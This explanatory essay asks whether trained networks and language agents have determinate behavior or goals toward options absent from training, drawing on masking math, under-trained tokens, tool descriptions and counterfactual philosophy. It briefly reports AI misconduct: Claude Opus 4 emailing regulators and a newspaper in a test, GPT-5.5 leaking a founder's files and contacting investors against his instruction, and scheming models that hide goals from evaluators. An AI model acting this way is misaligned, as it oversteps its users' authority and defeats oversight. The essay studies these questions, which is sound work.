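# Whether a trained system has determinate goals for options it has never been able to take

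## The question and the background it needs

People who write about AI safety often say that a well-behaved system would act differently if it could. They say it would copy itself off its developer's servers, seize power, or report its user to the police, though it has never had the means to do so. A claim like this, about what would happen under conditions that don't hold, is called a counterfactual. It usually includes a second claim, that the system already has a goal the act would serve. What could make either claim true is partly a question about neural networks, the kind of program behind present-day AI, and partly a much older philosophical question about how a thing can have a property it has never shown.

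The best-known version of the question concerns deception. In *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2023) asked whether an advanced system might perform well in training in order to gain power later. He put the chance at about 25 percent if standard training methods produced a goal-directed system that was somewhat above human level and aware of its own situation. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as quoted by the security association ASIS International, calls systems misaligned when they have goals that conflict with the intentions of developers, users or society. A system can meet that definition without having acted on its goals.

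Reassuring claims about AI models, like alarming ones, are judgments about situations that have mostly not come up. In February 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, argued in a risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 had no "dangerous coherent misaligned goals", meaning goals that could lead it to catastrophic sabotage and that would operate across a wide range of ordinary uses. Anthropic conceded that a model could in principle decide that it could not risk getting caught and so never act, in which case a clean record would not be enough to show alignment. The company thought this very unlikely for current models because it expected to see intermediate failures first. UK AISI, the British government's AI testing institute, found that two newer Claude models did not spontaneously try to sabotage safety research, but added that this could not show they never would. *Making sense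 of the misalignment risk model* (2026), a blog post on Anthropic's August risk report, lists among the company's claims that misbehavior in deployment with no sign of it in training is highly unlikely. By the release of a later model, Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic had raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from very low to low, citing incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

### What a trained network is

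A neural network is a long calculation. It takes in numbers that represent, for example, the squares of a maze or the words of a letter, combines them layer after layer with many other numbers called weights, and outputs a few numbers. The weights start out more or less random, and training sets their values.

Training adjusts a network's weights using examples, rewards, or both in turn, and the weights stay fixed once it ends. With examples, the network gets an input and the answer its developers want, and the training program adjusts every weight slightly to make that answer more probable. With rewards, the network acts, a program or a person scores the result, and the training program makes the actions that led to high scores more probable. Language models get most of their training by learning to predict what comes next in ordinary text. They then get a further round of examples and rewards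 that favors useful replies.

What comes out of the network is not yet an action. Suppose a network steers something around a grid and gives each of four moves a score, z₁ to z₄. The usual rule turns the scores into probabilities,

P(move i) = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + e^(z₃) + e^(z₄)),

and then draws a move at random with those probabilities. Scores of 3, 1, 0 and 0 for up, right, down and left come out as roughly 81, 11, 4 and 4 percent. A different rule, such as always making the highest-scoring move, would produce different behavior from the same weights. For that reason "trained system" will mean the network together with the rule that turns its outputs into actions. Its policy is the function from what it observes to the probabilities of its actions.

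The policy defines a response to every input the system can receive, whether or not the input resembles anything in the training record, that is, everything the system met and did during training. Given a pattern of static, or a maze with no exits and nine cheeses, the grid network still outputs four probabilities that add up to one, just as it does for the mazes it was trained on. Training adjusted the weights using only the training record, but the same weights produce the response to every other input. A trained system's generalization is how it behaves on inputs unlike those in its training. *Two Tales of AI Takeover*, a skeptical essay on the standard arguments for AI risk, treats those arguments as predictions about generalization, namely that a capable system that behaves one way during training will behave in a different, disturbing way once people put it to use.

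### Options and goals

An option is something a system can bring about by an action open to it in a situation. Some authors call this an "affordance". The same action can have different results in different situations. Pressing a light switch lights the room only if the switch is wired to the light, and somebody can change the wiring without changing the person at the switch. An untried option is one that the system has never been able to take, in training or since, so options it had but passed up don't count. For example, a clerk's record is fairly direct evidence of whether the clerk would steal from a safe if it includes ten years of holding the key and taking nothing, but not if the clerk has never had the key, however good the record is otherwise.

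In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith explains why the gap is hard to fill in the case that worries people most, where the option is a real chance to take control. A real test would give the system that chance, and if it went badly, the developer might not be able to try again. The developer therefore has to rely on what the system did with safe inputs. Carlsmith does not think this kind of inference is hopeless in general. He is quite confident that his best friend Bob would not kill him given the chance, though Bob has never had the chance. Much of the problem is working out what supports that confidence in Bob's case and whether anything similar supports it for a network.

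*Two Tales of AI Takeover* illustrates what it means to have a goal with a rat that has learned to walk three steps to a lever and press it when a note sounds. The experimenter then puts the rat six steps away and sounds the note again. If the rat takes three steps and paws the air, what it learned is better described as a list of movements. If it takes six steps and presses the lever, "it goes for the lever" predicts more than the list does. The essay attributes goals to a system only if it meets two conditions. First, its parts must push toward some stable end, at least within a given range of situations. An ant controlled by a parasite fails this condition because it forages for itself by day but climbs a blade of grass at night, where a grazing animal may swallow it. Second, the system must be able to get around obstacles to that end. A cactus fails this condition because it keeps growing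 spines even in a greenhouse where nothing will eat it.

As a working definition, a system has a goal if it reaches some end from varied starting points and around obstacles, and that end predicts its behavior better than a list of movements does. Philosophers disagree about whether a goal is an inner cause of such behavior or just the pattern in it, and this definition fits both views.

### A mouse and a letter-writer

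In a hypothetical example, a network steers a simulated mouse around a cage made of squares. It receives the whole grid as numbers (0 for floor, 1 for wall, 2 for cheese and 3 for the mouse) and picks one of four moves. In every training run, the cheese is on a random square, the network is rewarded when the mouse reaches it, and the outer wall has no opening. After a million runs, the mouse almost always goes to the cheese. Then someone replaces one square of the outer wall with a hatch, which appears in the grid as a 4. Moving up from the square below the hatch now takes the mouse out of the cage. The mouse has moved up many times, but never with that result, so leaving is an untried option that needs no new movement. The network has never received a 4 either, but it can still calculate a move because 4 is a number.

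A real network resembles this one, except that it had no hatch. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network that another team had trained to reach cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right corner region. When the cheese could be anywhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner instead, and in certain mazes it reached neither. Mini and colleagues examined about 5,000 mazes in which the paths to the cheese and the corner split, and the network reached the cheese in about 71 percent of them. Using three distances, such as the distance from where the paths split to the cheese, they could predict where the network would go about 82 percent of the time. They concluded that it pursued more than one goal, depending on the layout of the maze.

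The other example is an agent, a language model inside a program that carries out its commands. For months it has read the files in an office folder and drafted letters, and an employee has looked each draft over and sent it. One morning the office adds a tool that sends email to any address in the world, along with a line in the model's instructions explaining how to use it. The agent could always have produced the words of a letter to a newspaper. Now those words, in the right format, reach the newspaper. (There are several other ways for an option to be missing from training.)

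Developers test agents like this one. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, released with the model in May 2025, describes a test in which the model worked as an assistant at a simulated pharmaceutical company. Its instructions told it to act boldly in service of its values. The model came across evidence of falsified safety data from a drug trial, and before the simulated user could step in, it emailed a summary to regulators and copied in a news outlet.

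### Not knowing, and there being nothing to know

Julius Caesar had either an even or an odd number of hairs on his head on the morning he died, though nobody knows which and nobody will find out. For Hamlet, there is no answer to find, because Shakespeare never says whether the number is even and there is no head to count.

The evidence about Caesar leaves the answer underdetermined, meaning that the evidence does not settle it but some fact may. Hamlet's hair is indeterminate because no fact settles it. The two are easy to confuse when the subject is a trained system, since in both cases a researcher who looks through the training record will not find the answer. Looking further, for instance at the weights or at what the system does in a new test, is worthwhile only if the answer is underdetermined. A probability can be a definite answer, so a policy that gives the hatch 30 percent is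 not thereby indeterminate.

### Four questions in one

"The mouse would leave if it could" runs together at least four questions, and people who argue about it are often answering different ones.

*Is the behavior toward the option settled?* If the weights, the rule that picks the move, and one exact grid with a 4 in its outer wall are all fixed, the calculation has a result whether or not anyone runs it. The same is true for the agent and one exact stretch of text. This leaves open what the result for an input that never arrives has to do with what the mouse "would" do, and philosophers have found that kind of inference harder than it looks.

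The description of the option must also be exact enough for the question to have one answer. "If it had a hatch" leaves open where the hatch is, whether the grid shows it as a 4 or as ordinary floor, and how near the cheese is, and Mini and colleagues found that a difference of a few squares could coincide with a change of destination. The same problem arises with people. Carlsmith imagines an employee who could try to hack her company's payment system. She has even odds of getting away with it, and if she does, she gets about $10 million but has to live on the run. Whether she would steal depends on how much she likes her job, minds lying and fears getting caught, and with different odds or a different sum the answer might change even if she stayed the same. "It would report its user" is also inexact, because it leaves open what the email agent's instructions are and what its user is doing.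 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 often took very bold action when its instructions urged it to take initiative and its users were doing something egregiously wrong, and that subtler instructions produced similar but somewhat less extreme acts.

If the mouse goes through the hatch, that may or may not amount to pursuing a goal. It may have been heading out, or its weights may favor squares with high numbers, or it may have drifted up out of habit. *Why Did My Model Do That?* (2026) describes a similar puzzle for a language model. While improving an email to investors, the model finds in the company's files that the main client uses the product for surveillance of a whole population. Sometimes it adds a warning to the email, which could equally come from concern for human rights, concern about the legality of the business, concern for the investors, or reading something in the documents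 as an instruction. Anthropic's February report makes a related distinction between a model that pursues a dangerous goal consistently across many situations and one that adopts such a goal in a narrow set of them and does nothing to further or hide it elsewhere. Under the working notion of a goal, we could test whether the mouse has one by moving the hatch, blocking the direct path, and seeing whether it still gets out.

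The remaining question is whether a claim about what a system would do is *a fact about the system now, or about what it would become*. Suppose the mouse stumbles through the hatch once, finds cheese outside, and training continues. A thousand runs later it leaves whenever it can, but its weights are no longer those of the mouse that people were arguing about. An agent can change course even with its weights fixed, because each thing it reads or writes becomes part of its input for the next step. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) ran a simulation in which GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, worked on the laptop of a founder who was closing down his startup. In one run it helped him send investors a suspect figure for their final payout. It then found records of a $35,000 "consulting fee" to the founder's own account and passed facts from his files to the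 lawyer handling the closure. Later, while he was away, it warned the investors, though he had told it to stop. Its weights did not change during the run. Someone who says that the model "would have" exposed the founder from the start could mean that it was already set to do so and lacked only the evidence, or that reading the files turned it into something that would.

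## Ways an option can be missing from training

What determines a system's behavior toward an untried option depends on why the option was missing from training. Suppose the mouse's network had a fifth output, "dig", besides its four moves, and the training program switched it off in every run. Digging and leaving by the hatch would both be untried, but the program would have blocked digging, whereas the mouse was always free to go up and going up never led outside. In a third case, the email agent has never sent a letter by itself, but the one-line description of its new tool uses ordinary words that all appeared in its training. A blocked action is the simplest case, because a few lines of algebra give an exact answer.

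### A blocked action

A network that picks from a fixed set of actions usually ends with the same kind of calculation. Its earlier layers turn the situation s into a list of numbers called features, φ(s). Each action k has its own list of weights, w_k. The network multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results to get the action's score:

z_k = φ(s) · w_k

The exponential rule from the previous section, known as softmax, turns the scores into probabilities p_k. Suppose the network then takes action a and receives a reward R. In the simplest form of reward training, each action's weights change by

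Δw_k = η R (1[k = a] − p_k) φ(s),

where η is a small step size and 1[k = a] is 1 for the action taken and 0 for all the others. A positive reward raises the score of the action taken and lowers every other score in proportion to that action's probability.

To block, or "mask", action k, the program replaces its score with a huge negative number before applying softmax. This makes p_k effectively zero and k is never the action taken, so the bracket comes to 0 − 0 and w_k doesn't change. Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, work through a case with four equally probable actions. If the network takes the first one and earns a reward of 1, the four scores get pushes of +0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25. With the third action masked, the pushes are +0.67, −0.33, 0 and −0.33. An action that is masked throughout training keeps its initial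 random weights.

Suppose someone removes the mask in a situation where two trained actions score 3 and 1. Until now the network has taken them 88 and 12 percent of the time. The new action's score depends on the seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, including the starting weights. If one seed gives it a score of 4, its probability is

e⁴ / (e⁴ + e³ + e¹) = 54.6 / 77.4 ≈ 0.71.

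If another seed gives it −2, the same formula yields 0.135 / 22.9, or about 0.6 percent, so one mouse digs most of the time and the other almost never does.

Both answers are definite, because the weights that produce them already exist. But no reward for digging or for not digging shaped either answer. If someone swapped one set of digging weights for the other after training, the network would still behave the same way in every training situation, so the training record alone doesn't determine the behavior.

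The derivation assumes that training doesn't use weight decay, a common addition that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Enough weight decay would shrink the digging weights to almost nothing, so the score would be close to 0 in every situation and the mouse would dig about 4 percent of the time whatever the seed. That figure comes from the training method and, like the 71 percent, has little to do with digging.

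### What training contributes anyway

Training affects a blocked action indirectly, by changing the scores of the available actions. Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so trained scores of −7 and −9 give the same probabilities, 88 and 12 percent, as scores of 3 and 1. Two networks could have these different scores and behave identically throughout training. Yet a newly unblocked action with a score of 0 would have a probability of about 4 percent in the network with the higher scores and 99.9 percent in the other.

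In *Initializing New Word Embeddings for Pretrained Language Models*, Hewitt (2021) added three names from *The Lord of the Rings* to the vocabulary of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, after it had been trained. Each name got small random weights. When asked to continue a sentence about why dogs are great, the smallest version of the model kept writing the new names, mostly "Aragorn". The scores of its existing words were all far below zero, while the small weights gave the new names scores near zero, so the names took nearly all the probability. A larger version of GPT-2 didn't have the problem. Hewitt's best guess was that the low scores, which had no effect on the model's output until words were added, were an accident of optimization.

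Training also affects the blocked action through the features, which it shaped and which feed into every action's weights. If the mouse's features track its distance from the cheese, its tendency to dig will probably vary with that distance, though the random weights determine the direction. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) analyzes networks with extra outputs that training never targets. Those outputs change during training only because the layers beneath them change.

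Outputs that were never trained can still carry a lot of information. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes an experiment by Cloud and colleagues with a network that had learned to recognize handwritten digits. A second network learned only to copy three of the first one's extra outputs, and it then identified over half the digits in a standard test, where guessing would get about 10 percent. Li and colleagues explain that the effect depends on the two networks having the same starting weights. So the score for digging may reflect a lot of what the mouse's network has learned about cages and cheese, though none of that is about digging.

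### Taking the mask off

Huang and Ontañón also tried removing a mask from trained systems. Their agents played a small strategy game in which a worker gathers resources and carries them back to a base. At each step the agent picked a square on the map and gave an order to the unit there. The maps ranged from 16 to 576 squares, but usually only two squares held a unit the agent could command, and the mask blocked the rest.

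With the mask blocking invalid choices, the agents averaged 40 points on every map. Without it, the same agents averaged 33.5 on the smallest map, 25.9 on the next and about 17 on the two largest. On the second-largest map, they picked an invalid square about 165 times per game, in games of at most 200 steps. Giving orders to an empty square has no effect, but training had never lowered the agents' scores for those squares when the mask covered them. The agents still did far better than others that had trained without a mask and lost points for invalid choices. Those agents never averaged more than one point on the three larger maps.

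This is a looser test than the digging example because the mask changed during the game. A blocked square could become available when the worker stepped onto it, and its weights would then get some training. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) shows how strongly such training can carry over to situations where an action is blocked. It uses Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions, one of which, "descend", works only on a staircase. In agents trained with a mask, the network's probability of descending before the mask was applied was 30 to 50 percent even where the mask blocked it, compared with about 2 percent if all actions were equally likely. The agents had learned to descend on staircases, and because their features for staircases and other places were much alike, they also gave descending a high probability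 where it was impossible. How an agent acts when a mask is removed therefore depends heavily on whether the action was blocked everywhere or only in some situations.

### An old action with a new effect

Training adjusted the mouse's weights for going up in cages where going up only ever led to another square or into a wall. At the hatch, the mouse applies those same weights to a grid slightly different from any it has received before. It may leave because "up" scored well in similar-looking places, or stay because "up" scored badly next to the outer wall, but in both cases the score reflects what going up did during training.

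Zabounidis and colleagues also trained Craftax agents without a mask, so the agents could try to descend anywhere. Away from a staircase, the action had no effect and carried no penalty, but it wasted a step. It therefore did worse on average than the alternatives, and training lowered its score. Because places with and without stairs shared many features, the score also fell on staircases, where descending would have worked. The probability of descending there fell from about 2.3 percent to below 0.01 percent within 50 million frames of play.

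They also proved a limit for a simplified version of this setting, in which training changes the weights for each action but leaves the features alone. For n actions that start out equally probable, the probability of the useless action in a place the agent has not yet reached is at most

e^(−K) / n,

where K is the total drop in the action's score there, caused by training elsewhere. The result requires the action to be worse than some alternative everywhere the agent has been, and the new place to share features with the old ones. In the experiments, agents recovered only after they had reached staircases often enough to learn what descending did there.

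A system can therefore be very unlikely to take an untried option even if nothing in the system disfavors the option's effect. If the email agent had been trained in an office where attempts to send mail always failed, it might not use a working email tool for months. An observer could easily mistake this for respect for the office's rules.

### Inputs that training missed

A network can respond to a new effect before trying it only if its input marks the difference. The hatch's 4 marks it, and passes through the same weights as the numbers for walls and cheese. Many networks instead have a separate input for each kind of object, set to 1 when the object is there and 0 when it isn't. If the hatch input stayed at 0 throughout training, its weights would keep their initial values, because the change in a weight is proportional to the input it multiplies. When a hatch first appeared, those untrained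 weights would feed arbitrary numbers into an otherwise trained network.

Language models have a separate input for each token, a word or piece of a word in their vocabulary. Developers often build the vocabulary from different text than they use to train the model, so some tokens rarely appear in training. The best-known example is "SolidGoldMagikarp". In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) searched many models for tokens whose weights suggested they were under-trained, then checked these candidates by prompting the models to repeat them, a task that works with any normal token. They typically confirmed that between 0.1 and 1 percent of a model's vocabulary was under-trained. OpenAI's models before GPT-4o mishandled many such tokens. Some replied with a different word and then could not distinguish it from the original.

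In most of these models, each token has one list of weights for reading it and another for writing it. The reading weights of an unused token stay near their small starting values, or shrink toward zero under weight decay. The writing weights do get trained, because the token isn't masked and so is a possible next token at every step, though always a wrong one. Land and Bartolo explain that training pushes all such tokens in a similar direction, which lets the model reliably give them very low scores. Writing an unused token is therefore more like descending where there are no stairs than like the mouse's blocked digging.

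The problem persists in newer models. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) lists GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5 among those affected. It uses a broader definition, counting a token as faulty if the model can't repeat it, spell it or count its letters. About 12 percent of the vocabulary of Qwen3.8-27B, a Chinese open-weight model, is faulty by this definition. One example is "fortawesome", the name of an icon library. Given the name as a single token, a model described a game about building forts, but it described the library when given "fort awesome" as two words. Tang and colleagues fixed 85 percent of the faulty tokens across ten models, without changing any weights, by feeding in the same text as a series of more familiar pieces. The models could often handle the text once it reached them through trained weights.

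### A new tool in familiar words

A new tool reaches a language agent in the same way. When the office connects the email tool, it adds no weights to the model. The tool's name and description arrive as text, and the agent uses the tool by writing text in a certain format. Since the model's training covered those words, its behavior isn't determined by a set of random, untrained weights. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) states more generally that using an unfamiliar tool requires understanding its documentation rather than remembering past calls.

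Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared the two designs in *Chain-of-Tools*, using a small language model and 837 tools that had not appeared in training. One method gave every tool its own token, with weights that had to be learned from examples. It never chose the right new tool and kept choosing a few familiar ones. The other method calculated each tool's numbers from a written description. It chose correctly 10.4 percent of the time, and the right tool was among its top five choices 33.7 percent of the time. That is poor performance by an old model, but random guessing among the collection's 1,836 tools would almost never succeed.

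Training a model on some tools can also change how readily it uses tools left out of that training. *SCRIBE* (2025) trained a model to answer students' questions with a set of tools that didn't include web search. When web search was then made available for 192 questions, the model used it 25 times, compared with 7 times for the same model before that training.

Much of a description's effect comes from its wording. In *Automating Android Build Repair* (2025), an agent that fixed broken software builds succeeded 74.0 percent of the time. Replacing the names of its tools with labels such as "tool_A" lowered the success rate only to 73.5 percent, but hiding the key words in the descriptions lowered it to 63.4 percent. Names can matter more in other settings. When *Live API-Bench* (2025) replaced function names with numbered labels and left other information in place, performance dropped slightly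 on one set of tasks and collapsed on two others.

Models bring associations from their training even to made-up words. *Lomekwi* (2026) tested whether agents could discover how unfamiliar objects worked, and gave the objects nonsense names such as "mifkand" and "varmkey". The names sounded like fantasy, and the models responded as if they were playing a fantasy game. In one run, Anthropic's Opus made up a "wardbane", a "rune-sphere" and a hint, none of which were in the game.

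### How new is a described option?

An email tool is far less foreign to a language model than digging is to the mouse. The model's training text includes many accounts of people who wrote to regulators or newspapers, including why they did it and what happened to them afterwards. When the agent reads that it can email anyone in the world, its response draws on these accounts. Two agents that differed only in their random starting weights would both have learned what a newspaper is, though they might still act differently.

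But a familiar description can leave out things that matter. *Lightweight Tool Probing* (2026) gives the example of a file-reading tool that can use each access code only once. Agents can fail with unfamiliar tools even when the documentation is accurate, so the paper proposes letting them try the tools in a safe setting first and keep notes on the results. A familiar name can also mislead. One of the tests in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) keeps a tool's old name but changes its description to forbid the old use, so an agent that goes by the name will get it wrong. Conversely, *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (2026) renames "click" as "press" and then as "ZAP" to see whether trained agents had learned the meaning of an action or only its label.

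Knowing what an option is doesn't determine whether an agent will take it. The training text includes accounts of employees who went to the press, spoke to their manager first or kept quiet. The description of the email tool is consistent with all three. Which pattern the agent follows depends on its other instructions, its later training and the details of the case, as it did when Claude Opus 4 wrote to regulators after being told to act boldly. If the model has goals, they may also depend on concepts that don't clearly apply to the new option.

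The office could also give the agent the same power without describing it. Suppose someone changes the settings so that every draft saved in the folder is sent immediately to its addressee, and nobody tells the agent. Like a mouse whose hatch looks just like the wall, the agent gets the same input as it would have without the change, so it is just as likely to write any given letter. It can now reach a newspaper, but its training on stories about whistleblowers affects its behavior no more than it did before.

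## What makes a claim about an untaken option true

Suppose the office never connects the email tool, and the agent drafts letters until the office retires it. A former employee still insists that it would have written to a newspaper if it could. No event will ever correspond to that claim. Yet people often accept similar claims, such as that a dry match thrown away unused would have lit if someone had struck it. Philosophers also use such claims to explain other notions. On a common first account, for example, a fragile glass is one that would break if someone dropped it.

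A struck match lights only if there is oxygen in the room, the match is dry, the wind is light, and so on. Someone who says that an unstruck match would have lit if struck takes those facts for granted, but can't take every fact for granted, because one fact is that the match didn't light. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) explains, Nelson Goodman pointed out in 1947 that it is circular to keep only the facts that would still have held if someone had struck the match, because that rule uses one counterfactual to explain another.

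### The nearest situations

Stalnaker (1968), in *A Theory of Conditionals*, started from how people decide whether to believe an "if" sentence. They add the "if" part to their beliefs, change whatever else they must to stay consistent, and check whether the "then" part follows. To turn this into a condition for truth, Stalnaker used possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. A function f takes the "if" part A and a world w, and picks out one world where A is true and which otherwise differs as little as possible from w. Then

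"if A, B" is true in w exactly when B is true in f(A, w).

David Lewis developed a similar theory at about the same time, but ranked worlds by how similar they are to the actual one and allowed ties. For Lewis, "if A, B" is true when some world with both A and B is closer to the actual world than every world with A but not B. In simple cases, this means B holds in all the closest worlds where A holds.

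"Similar" can't mean similar overall. Kit Fine objected to that reading with a story in which President Nixon has a button that launches nuclear missiles and never presses it. If Nixon had pressed it, there would have been a nuclear war. But a world where he presses it and a short circuit stops the missiles is much more like ours than a world in ruins, so overall similarity would make that claim false. It would also make almost any untried option look harmless. A world where the agent emails a newspaper and a server fault loses the message is more like ours than one where the newspaper prints the story on its front page.

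Lewis answered by ranking what makes a possible world close to ours. Avoiding large breaches of the laws of nature matters most, followed by matching actual history exactly for as long as possible, and then by avoiding small breaches. Rough resemblance in how things turn out afterwards counts for little or nothing. On this ranking, the world to consider is just like ours until the office connects the tool, and events then unfold as they normally would.

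In the world where the agent can send email, it has the weights it has now. But someone might say that if the agent had been able to send email, its developers would have trained it to use email properly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example about a thrill-seeking friend sitting on the edge of a roof. One claim is that if the friend had jumped, the fall would have been fatal. Another is that there would have been a net, because the friend isn't suicidal. Both sound reasonable, but the second changes more of the past. An argument about the email agent can go wrong in the same way if one person keeps today's weights and the other imagines a different training run.

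### Bizet and Verdi

Stalnaker's function always picks a single world, and in that world B is either true or false. So either "if A, B" or "if A, not B" must be true, as long as A is possible. Philosophers call this principle conditional excluded middle. For the email agent, it means that the agent either would have written to the newspaper or would not have.

The standard counterexample comes from W. V. O. Quine. The composer Georges Bizet was French and Giuseppe Verdi was Italian. If they had been compatriots, would Bizet have been Italian, or would Verdi have been French? A world where both are French seems just as close to ours as one where both are Italian. Lewis concluded that it is false that Bizet would have been Italian, because he isn't in some of the closest worlds, and also false that he would not have been, because he is in others. Lewis therefore rejected the principle.

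Stalnaker kept conditional excluded middle, the principle that either B would have been true if A had been, or B would have been false if A had been true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Debates over Counterfactual Principles*, he took similarity between worlds to be vague. If we suppose that Bizet and Verdi had been compatriots, nothing settles which of two worlds his selection function picks. On one way of making similarity precise, Bizet would have been Italian, and on another, Verdi would have been French. Each claim is therefore indeterminate, but "one or the other" is true because every way of making similarity precise makes one of them true.

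Shaffer (2016), in *What if Bizet and Verdi Had Been Compatriots?*, thinks this makes the meaning of "if" vaguer than it needs to be. In Shaffer's view, people can't choose between the claims because both fit equally well with the rest of what they believe. That would explain their hesitation even if each claim is definitely true or false.

Ordinary speech supports the principle. According to *Talking about worlds*, even Lewis conceded that it sounds contradictory to deny both that Bizet would be Italian if he and Verdi were compatriots and that he would not be. Another argument is that most people say a fair coin that nobody flipped has a 50 percent chance of being one that would have landed heads if flipped, and the same for tails. These chances add up to 100 percent, so there is no chance that neither claim is true.

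But the principle also seems to imply that there is a fact about how the unflipped coin would have landed. Todd, Rabern and Schwarz, in *Illusions of Commutativity*, try to explain the evidence from ordinary speech without accepting such facts. *Consequences of conditional excluded middle* accepts both the principle and the surprising result that facts about what things are actually like do not fix facts about what would happen. In that case, two email agents with identical weights, in identical offices, could differ in what they would have written, and nobody could find the difference by examining them.

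### Saul's siege and Curley's bribe

Theologians argued about a version of this problem in the 1580s. The Jesuit Luis de Molina held that God knows what every possible creature would freely do in every possible situation, a doctrine called middle knowledge. "Freely" here means that nothing causes the creature to choose one way rather than another.

*Middle Knowledge and the Problem of Evil* (Adams, 1977) retells a Bible story that was a favorite piece of evidence. David, in the city of Keilah, asks God whether Saul will besiege the city and whether the townspeople will hand David over to him. God answers yes to both. David leaves, so neither happens.

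Adams asks what could make it true that Saul would have besieged the city if David had stayed. An ordinary prediction can be true because the event later happens, but this siege never happened. David's staying also would not have made the siege inevitable, because then Saul would not have acted freely. Saul did intend to attack, but people change their minds and act out of character. In Adams's view, Saul's intentions and character support only the claim that he would *probably* have besieged the city. This is called the grounding objection because, if it is right, nothing in the world grounds the stronger claim.

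Alvin Plantinga, a philosopher who defends middle knowledge, gave an example where the answer seems clear. Curley Smith, a mayor of Boston, takes a $35,000 bribe to drop his opposition to a freeway, and Plantinga asks whether he would still have taken a bribe if it had been $36,000. Adams agrees that he would, but gives a reason that does not help with Saul. Smith did take a bribe, and another thousand dollars would not have prevented that or made it less likely.

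This explanation does not extend to a smaller bribe. Smith might have been less willing to take $20,000, so the fact that he took $35,000 does not settle whether he would have accepted the smaller amount. A claim about an untried option is even harder to settle, because the system has never taken that option under any conditions.

Defenders of middle knowledge have several replies. The Jesuit Francisco Suárez held that each possible person has the property of being someone who would do a certain thing in a certain situation, and that nothing further explains this. Adams finds this hard to refute but can't make sense of it. Plantinga appealed to the possible worlds most like the actual one, where Saul keeps his character and attacks. Adams answers that Saul's character left him able to hold back, so his having the same character in those worlds can't make it true that he would have attacked.

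Plantinga also doubted that every truth needs something to make it true (a truth-maker). Craig (2001) develops this reply in *Middle Knowledge, Truth-Makers, and the "Grounding Objection"*, arguing that it is far from evident that claims about free choices need truth-makers, or that they lack them. Sijuwade (2022), in *Middle Knowledge and the Grounding Objection*, instead argues that their truth-makers are in other possible worlds, which he takes to be real. Cowan, in *The grounding objection to middle knowledge revisited*, judges the replies he examines inadequate.

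Even if one of these replies works, it does little to help someone find out what a particular agent would do. If a claim about the agent is true without anything making it true, or is made true by facts about another world, we can't learn that it is true by examining the agent's weights or behavior.

The whole dispute assumes that free choices have no determining causes, as Adams (1973) pointed out in *Middle Knowledge*. Adams later considered a butcher who has ground beef to sell and no reason to refuse a customer. It seems certain that the butcher would have sold a pound to anyone who asked. Adams thought that either the butcher's character would have caused him to sell it, or there was a minute chance of refusal that people normally ignore. He admitted that neither answer fully satisfied him. With a network, the engineer decides whether the choice is caused or left partly to chance.

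### One exact input

Suppose the mouse always makes the highest-scoring move, and its network is given one exact grid with a hatch. If the scores are again 3, 1, 0 and 0, the mouse goes up. Many worlds in which the grid arrives may be equally close to ours, such as one where it arrives at nine o'clock and one where it arrives at ten. The mouse goes up in all of them, provided the weights stay the same and the hardware does the arithmetic the same way each time. Stalnaker and Lewis therefore agree that the mouse would go up. The grounding objection also fails here, because the weights that produce the move exist now, whether or not the grid ever arrives.

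One exact input determines less of what the email agent would do. If the agent always picks the highest-scoring next token, the weights and the prompt determine its first email to the newspaper, but its second also depends on what the reporter writes back.

Most language models instead draw their tokens at random, as the mouse originally drew its moves. With the same four scores, the mouse then has about an 81 percent chance of going up. Adams described Saul as being in this position. "It would probably go up" means that, if the mouse were given the grid, going up would have a probability of about 81 percent, and the weights make that definitely true. It is not a guess at a hidden fact about which move the mouse would make, because there is no such fact.

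Philosophers disagree about when a high chance is enough for a plain "would". One proposal sets a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 99 percent, and on each of 1,000 mornings the agent has an independent 0.1 percent chance of writing to the newspaper. For any given morning, "it would not write" passes easily. Taken together, those 1,000 claims imply that it would not write on any morning, but the chance of that is only

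0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37.

So each claim passes, but the claim that they are all true does not.

Hajek (2025) argues for replacing similarity with chances. On his view, a plain "would" claim is true only if the outcome would have a 100 percent chance, which makes most ordinary counterfactuals false. Even "if I were in my office, I would breathe normally" is false, because quantum mechanics allows a tiny chance that all the air in the room ends up outside. Karen Lewis replies that people rightly ignore such possibilities in ordinary conversation.

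That reply works better for the air in an office than for a network. Softmax gives every available move some probability, and the mouse has about a 4 percent chance of going down. People also cannot always ignore small chances when they worry that an agent might do something catastrophic, since a small chance may be the whole reason for asking. In such cases, giving the probability is more useful than saying what the agent would or would not do.

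### Replaying the dice

One way to get a definite answer despite random sampling is to keep the random result the same and change only the choice. Suppose a friend offers you a bet on heads, you decline, and the coin lands heads. Your friend says that if you had bet, you would have won. This sounds right because betting would not have affected the toss.

Researchers can do the same with a language model. The Gumbel-max trick adds a random number to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. If the random numbers come from a Gumbel distribution, each token is picked with exactly its softmax probability. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) uses this trick to find random numbers that could have produced a given text, then changes the model and generates the text again with the same numbers. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) changes the prompt instead, to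 produce versions of a student's writing that should earn a different score.

In an invented example, the email agent chooses between leaving a note for the employee, which scores 2, and writing to the newspaper, which scores 0. Adding random numbers of 0.1 and 1.5 gives totals of 2.1 and 1.5, so it leaves the note. A different prompt would have made both scores 1. With the same random numbers, the totals would then have been 1.1 and 2.5, and it would have written to the newspaper.

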